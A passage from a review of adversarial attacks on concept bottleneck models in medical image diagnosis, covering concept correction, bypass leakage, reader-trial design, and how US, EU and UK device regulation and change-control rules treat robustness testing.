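Something similar happens without an attacker. According to Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, work by Gregory Verghese and others showed that correcting only some wrong concepts can leave a prediction worse than correcting none. Lai and colleagues studied such effects on three collections of breast ultrasound images. They entered experts' annotations as corrections and measured how the loss on the true diagnosis changed. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the average increase in loss from harmful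 corrections and $\mathcal{G}$ the average decrease from helpful ones, both taken over all corrections, then:

$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \mathcal{H} - \mathcal{G}$$

To see whether training could make corrections safer, the team compared models trained to do well in the worst case, whichever concepts the clinician corrects, with models trained for the average case. Both versions had the same starting predictions. In all 21 comparisons, which overlap in their data and models, worst-case training reduced the benefit of corrections more than the harm. On one collection, it reduced harm by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073. A model can therefore seem safe to correct because it hardly responds to corrections.

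Even perfect corrections sometimes improve diagnosis only slightly. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a test in which software replaced every wrong concept with the true one. The AUC for diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but only by 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses. The test assumes that someone already knows which concepts are wrong, but a clinician facing an attack would have to find them.

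### Correcting every finding

If a clinician corrects all the findings, an ordinary CBM has no remaining input from the attacked image $x'$. Its diagnosis depends only on the clinician's values $c$. A model with a path around the bottleneck still receives other image features $r(x')$:

$$\hat{y} = f(c) \quad \text{(ordinary CBM)}, \qquad \hat{y} = f\big(c,\, r(x')\big) \quad \text{(with a bypass)}$$

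Once a clinician has corrected every finding, perturbing the image cannot change an ordinary CBM's diagnosis, as long as the clinician's own reading is right. If the model has a bypass around the concepts, the attack can still influence the diagnosis even when every finding is correct.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) observed this difference in photographs with random noise. After they corrected every concept, ordinary CBMs were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers that can carry extra image information, remained much less accurate on noisy images. Their own model, MixCEM, reduces this extra information when its concept predictions are uncertain. This helped with noise, but it would have little effect if an attacker produced false concept scores that were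 confident. The experiments used images of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects, and did not test medical images or deliberate attacks.

An ultrasound model shows why developers should check for such hidden information. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two radiologists agreed that the model's heatmaps highlighted the right regions for its concepts. When the researchers set every concept score above 0.1 to zero, the AUC for diagnosis fell from 86.7% to 70.2%, which shows that the concepts mattered. But 70.2% is still well above chance, so useful information remained in very low scores or reached the diagnosis some other way. A clinician who reads only the high-scoring concepts would not see that information.

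Correcting every finding also removes much of the reason for using the model, because a radiologist who has assessed all ten knee findings has already done most of the grading. In practice, clinicians will correct a few findings at most, so the protection depends on whether they choose the right ones.

### The clinical evidence a robustness claim needs

Attack tests on a computer can't show how patients would fare, because clinicians may correct a model's errors or adopt them. A developer who claims that a CBM is robust in clinical use should first show that it works on unaltered images from several hospitals and scanners. In the eye-tracking study, the dermatology model's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% on images from familiar sources to 76.9% on an external set. An ordinary network's fell from 83.6% to 77.1%, so the explainable model lost its advantage. *Beyond Explanation* reports that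 an ultrasound CBM was as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, but on images similar to its training data, which is an easier test. The developer should also repeat the attacks at each site, because if a new scanner moves a bone-spur score closer to its cut-off, a smaller perturbation may be enough to push it across.

Concept accuracy needs to be measured separately from diagnostic accuracy at every site. On one of their ultrasound collections, Lai and colleagues' models distinguished benign from malignant lesions moderately well, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, but for all six groups of findings they were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. A clinician who tried to spot an attack by looking for wrong findings would find many even when there was no attack. Averages over all concepts can also hide failures on rare findings, as *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* acknowledges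 about its own results.

Results should also cover patient subgroups. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* tested a melanoma classifier at several hospitals, which is stronger evidence than most CBMs have. But all the hospitals were in Germany, and patients with the darkest skin types were underrepresented. The classifier was not a CBM, and the study did not examine whether it changed dermatologists' treatment decisions. A subgroup analysis of a CBM should test the concepts too, since a colour-based criterion may work less well on dark skin even if overall accuracy looks acceptable.

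Testing the claim also requires a reader trial in which some images have been attacked and clinicians make real diagnostic decisions with the model's findings on screen. No such trial of a medical CBM appears to have been published. Zhou and colleagues showed altered images to radiologists without any findings from a model, and Chanda and colleagues showed named findings to dermatologists on images that had not been attacked.

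*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes a study in which ten radiologists diagnosed the same 720 breast exams, with each exam blurred to a different degree for each radiologist. The researchers could then compare readings of the same exam at different levels of blur without showing it to anyone twice. A CBM trial could use this design with clean and attacked images, and vary whether readers see only the model's diagnosis or its findings too. It should include both correct diagnoses with false findings and wrong diagnoses with findings that support them. Attacked images should be uncommon, so that readers do not become unusually suspicious.

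The trial should count how often clinicians correct a false finding, how often their final diagnosis is wrong, and how often they change a correct result to a wrong one on a clean image. It would also have to be large. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians made about 1,700 diagnoses with the criteria on screen. If the model was wrong on 19% of them, only about 330 involved a model mistake. Reliably detecting a rise in agreement with wrong advice from 63% to 68% would require roughly 1,400 readings where the model is wrong with the findings shown, and another 1,400 without them, even if every reading were independent.

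## What regulators require before clinical use

A company that wants to sell a CBM for diagnosis must first satisfy medical device law. No rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires an interpretable model, and none sets a limit on how often an attack may succeed. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, but the relevant duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

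| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (US) | Binding | Reasonable assurance that the device is secure |
| Premarket cybersecurity guidance (US) | Final guidance, not binding | A threat model and security tests |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software (US) | Draft, not binding | Names attacks that mislead a model |
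| Guidance on predetermined change control plans (US) | Final guidance, not binding | Nothing specific; covers planned retraining |
| Medical Device Regulation, MDR (EU) | Binding | Information security in general |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 (EU) | Law, but applies to medical devices from August 2028 | Names adversarial examples |
| MDCG 2025-6 (EU) | Guidance, not binding | Explains how the AI Act adds to the MDR |
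| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (UK) | Binding | State-of-the-art software validation in general |

A maker may depart from guidance if it can meet the law another way.

### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may go on sale. Makers of software that reads X-rays usually take the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

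Congress added section 524B in December 2022. It covers devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A knee model that receives X-rays over a hospital network would almost certainly qualify. Its maker must give FDA three things:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product is on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
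- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of security, with regular updates and faster patches for critical vulnerabilities
- a list of the product's software components, including open-source ones.

The required list of software components could reveal that a CBM is built on CLIP, which anyone can download and attack. But it is unclear whether pretrained weights count as a software component under the law.

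Section 524B doesn't mention adversarial perturbations. A bone-spur score that flips when each pixel changes by two grey levels is arguably a vulnerability, even if nobody has broken into the system. FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance, reissued in June 2025, somewhat supports this broader reading of "vulnerability". It recommends that makers map out how someone could attack the whole system and judge each risk by how easily an attacker could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to future attacks. Under that approach, the lack of any confirmed perturbation attack in health care would not excuse a maker from considering one.

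The recommended tests come from ordinary software security and include penetration testing and feeding the software malformed files. "Robustness" there means that the program handles bad input. A knee model could pass all of these tests without being tested against adversarial attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD).

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, lists model evasion in its cybersecurity section, alongside poisoned training data and model theft. Model evasion means crafting inputs to make a model err. The draft also recommends results for patient subgroups and, in its appendices, usability evaluation and a model card, which is a short summary of a model's data, performance and limits.

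The draft is marked "not for implementation". King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) notes that FDA missed its own deadline of September 2024 for publishing it. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) lists finalising it among FDA's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Until it is final, the clearest American statement that makers should consider adversarial inputs has no official force, though a careful maker would probably follow it anyway.

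### European Union

The MDR classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, or in class IIb if the decision could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery. Knee grades influence decisions about knee replacement, so a knee model could well be in class IIb. In both classes, the maker must undergo assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products.

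Under the safety requirements of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and state what protection against unauthorised access the software needs. These requirements don't mention adversarial examples. A notified body could still ask for an attack test on the grounds that such tests are now state of the art, but the MDR doesn't require it to.

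The AI Act is more specific. It treats a medical AI product as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body, and three of its articles matter most for a CBM:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker tested and that users can expect.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.
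- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15(5), the system must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker's measures must address poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples.

A displayed finding is an output, so Article 15(5) should cover an attack that falsifies a bone spur finding without changing the grade. A maker who tests only the grade would meet only part of the duty. Makers could argue that the words "where appropriate" limit the duty, because few people have a reason to tamper with knee X-rays.

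The reference to unauthorised third parties also fits the fraud scenarios badly, because a dermatologist who perturbs a photograph before sending it to an insurer may be an authorised user of the system. The insurer's model might not be a medical device if its purpose is to check claims rather than diagnose patients.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15 unchanged. Notified bodies will check compliance as part of the MDR procedure, so there will be no separate approval.

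The same regulation could still weaken Article 15 for medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where makers can skip AI Act requirements because another law, such as the MDR, protects people at least as well. The MDR would be a poor substitute on adversarial examples because it doesn't mention them. Another new provision treats products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but CBM makers can't use this provision because that act excludes devices under the MDR.

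The EU is negotiating a change that would stop most of the AI Act from applying directly to medical devices. The European Commission proposed it in December 2025 in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), which would amend the MDR and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Commission would instead have to take the act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed device rules. EU governments and Parliament declined to make this change in the Digital Omnibus, but the MDR reform that contains it continues. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could still take medical devices out of the AI Act.

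EU governments agreed their position on the reform on 8 December 2026. They want simpler rules for devices that use AI and minimum technical requirements for cybersecurity, according to the Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). Parliament has not yet adopted its position, although its health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the testing organisations object that the governments' position lowers safety requirements for AI. They have a commercial interest in more independent testing, but their concern is reasonable for adversarial examples, because a general cybersecurity requirement might cover stolen passwords and unpatched servers without requiring anyone to test the model by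 attacking it.

MDCG 2025-6, which the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published in June 2025, explains how the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) apply together. It advises manufacturers to cover both laws in one set of technical documents and one quality management system. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not raise a device's MDR class. The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus, so the 2027 date it gives for medical devices is outdated.

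### United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Makers must validate software according to the state of the art, but no provision deals with AI or adversarial inputs. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so evidence prepared for the AI Act may reach British hospitals indirectly. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR, so the MDR reform matters there too. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the reform to Parliament.

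The British regulator, the MHRA, has issued joint, non-binding principles with the FDA and Health Canada. In one, the regulators ask makers to assess how the clinician and the model perform together. In the principles on transparency, they ask makers to communicate a model's logic "when available", accepting that for some models it won't be.

### Do displayed findings satisfy the rules?

Regulators in all three places can authorise an ordinary network that shows only a grade. The AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability, but Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but that right applies to a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring, that doesn't include medical devices as such.

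In the United States, a CBM that analyses X-rays is regulated as a medical device, however clearly it presents its findings. Device law exempts some software that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, but Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption.

Not setting a numerical threshold is defensible, because no single figure would suit every product. A perturbation budget of 2/255 means something different on a 12-bit X-ray than on an 8-bit photograph, and a false bone spur matters less than a missed melanoma. But without a threshold, a maker can choose a weak attack, a small budget and a generous definition of success. European technical standards may eventually narrow these choices, but for now a reviewer has to ask why the maker made them.

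Displayed concepts can help a maker meet Articles 13 and 14, since a radiologist can check a named finding against the film and correct it, but they don't prove compliance on their own. If perturbations can falsify the findings, the output becomes harder to interpret correctly. The display can also be incomplete. XpertXAI, for example, shows two of the 17 concepts its decision tree uses. In the 2024 dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians were no less likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis when they saw the criteria behind it. A maker who relies on the concepts for human oversight should have to show that clinicians catch errors with them.

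No maker of a well-known authorised product describes it as a concept bottleneck model (CBM). One could have gone unnoticed, because FDA's public list of AI devices does not record each product's model type. The nearest familiar example is KOALA, knee software that FDA cleared in 2019 to help doctors assess joint-space width, bone spurs, sclerosis and the overall grade. However, showing findings beside a grade does not by itself make a product a CBM.

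### An evidence file for a knee model

A company that wanted to sell the ten-finding knee model in both the United States and the EU would probably make at least seven claims.

| Claim | Evidence | US basis | EU basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade is accurate | Tests on new patients from several hospitals and scanners, with subgroup results | 510(k) review; draft AI guidance | MDR clinical evaluation; AI Act Art. 15 |
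| Each finding is accurate | Error for every finding against expert readers, including rare findings | 510(k) review, if the findings are part of the intended use | MDR clinical evaluation; AI Act Art. 15 |
| The grade depends only on the displayed findings | Design documents showing no bypass; a test that feeds the displayed values back in | Draft AI guidance, on describing the model | AI Act Art. 13 and technical documentation |
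| Faint perturbations rarely falsify a finding or the grade | Attacks on both outputs, with and without the other held fixed | Section 524B; cybersecurity guidance; draft AI guidance | MDR information security; AI Act Art. 15(5) |
| The software rejects X-rays altered after capture | Tests of digital signatures from the scanner to the model | Section 524B; cybersecurity guidance | MDR information security; AI Act Art. 15(5) |
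| Radiologists notice and correct false findings | A reader trial with some attacked images | Usability evaluation in the draft AI guidance | MDR rules on use errors; AI Act Art. 14 |
| Updates do not make the product worse | Repeated tests with limits set in advance | Change control plan or new 510(k) | MDR quality management; AI Act rules on modifications |

Only the first claim is unavoidable. A company that showed the grade but hid the findings could drop the second, third and sixth claims, and would have less to test against attacks. The rules therefore give companies a mild incentive not to display concepts, even though lawmakers want people to be able to oversee these systems.

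For the fourth claim, the company could use the test protocol described earlier, but it has to choose the perturbation budget and the acceptable failure rate itself. It might argue that two grey levels is the right budget because radiologists can't see such changes, and then set a stricter limit for joint-space narrowing than for bone spurs because the grade depends on it more. Sinha and colleagues' attacks on a similar model would not be enough for this row of the table, because the perturbation sizes are unclear.

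The fifth claim is the easiest to support and may be the most useful. A digital signature shows that a file has changed since the scanner produced it, no matter how small the change is or how fragile the model is. It can't detect tampering that happens before the scanner signs the image.

Device law also limits how the company may advertise the results. The MDR forbids claims that could mislead users about safety or performance, and American law forbids false or misleading labelling. If the company had tested the model only against random noise, calling it "robust" without disclosing that limit could mislead a hospital worried about attacks.

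Published studies would form part of the regulatory file, but a study can follow any of the three main reporting standards without including an adversarial attack. TRIPOD+AI, which covers prediction models, calls for researchers to report differences in performance between places or groups if they examined them. STARD-AI, which covers diagnostic accuracy studies, adds items on the data, the model and possible bias. CONSORT-AI, which covers randomised trials, comes closest to calling for adversarial testing because it includes an item on analysing performance errors or explaining why this was not done.

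### When retraining changes the findings

After authorisation, a researcher might report that faint noise can make the model miss bone spurs. If this counts as a vulnerability, section 524B requires the maker to address it, and quickly if it is critical. Routine security patches don't usually need FDA review, but the obvious fix here is adversarial training, which changes how the model processes every X-ray, including unaltered ones.

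The simplified knee formula from the previous section, $0.9\,n + 0.15\,s$, shows what can go wrong. It gives a knee with severe narrowing ($n = 3$) and a moderate spur ($s = 2$) a grade of 3.0. Suppose that retraining makes the concept predictor more cautious, so that every score shrinks to 80% of its old value. If the label predictor stays the same, the grade falls:

$$0.9 \times 2.4 + 0.15 \times 1.6 = 2.4$$

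The software now rounds the knee to grade 2, and a patient who might have qualified for surgery appears not to. The maker can repair this by refitting the label predictor to the new scores, which raises the weights to 1.125 and 0.1875 and returns the grade to 3.0. But the screen now shows moderate narrowing instead of severe. If a radiologist corrects it to 3, the result is:

$$1.125 \times 3 + 0.1875 \times 1.6 \approx 3.7$$

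An accurate correction has made the grade wrong, and a manufacturer who compared only the old and new grades would miss this. Tests after retraining should therefore cover the findings, the grade and the effect of corrections, and should repeat the attacks. Doctors who follow a patient over several years may also mistake a change in the software for a change in the knee if the old version read last year's X-ray and the new version reads this year's.

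American law lets a maker get such an update approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version, issued in August.

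A plan for the knee model would have to set limits that account for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unattacked images. Sinha and colleagues' defence raised the typical grade error by 0.05. If the plan allowed a rise of at most 0.02, the maker could not release a model with that defence under it. A limit of 0.05 would allow the release, but patients whose images nobody attacks would get less accurate grades in return for protection against a rare threat. It seems better to agree on the limit with the regulator in advance than in the days after someone publishes an attack. Without a suitable plan, the maker needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is likely when every score changes.

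In the EU, the AI Act will also distinguish between planned and unplanned changes. The maker will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the product's purpose. The MDR separately requires makers to manage design changes within their quality system and to tell their notified body about substantial ones.

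The transition rules could discourage companies from retraining models to resist attacks. Under the Digital Omnibus, a model on the market before 2 August 2028 stays outside the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The European Union did not specify in this rule whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If it does, a company that retrains an older knee model for robustness will have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that leaves a vulnerable model unchanged can keep selling it.
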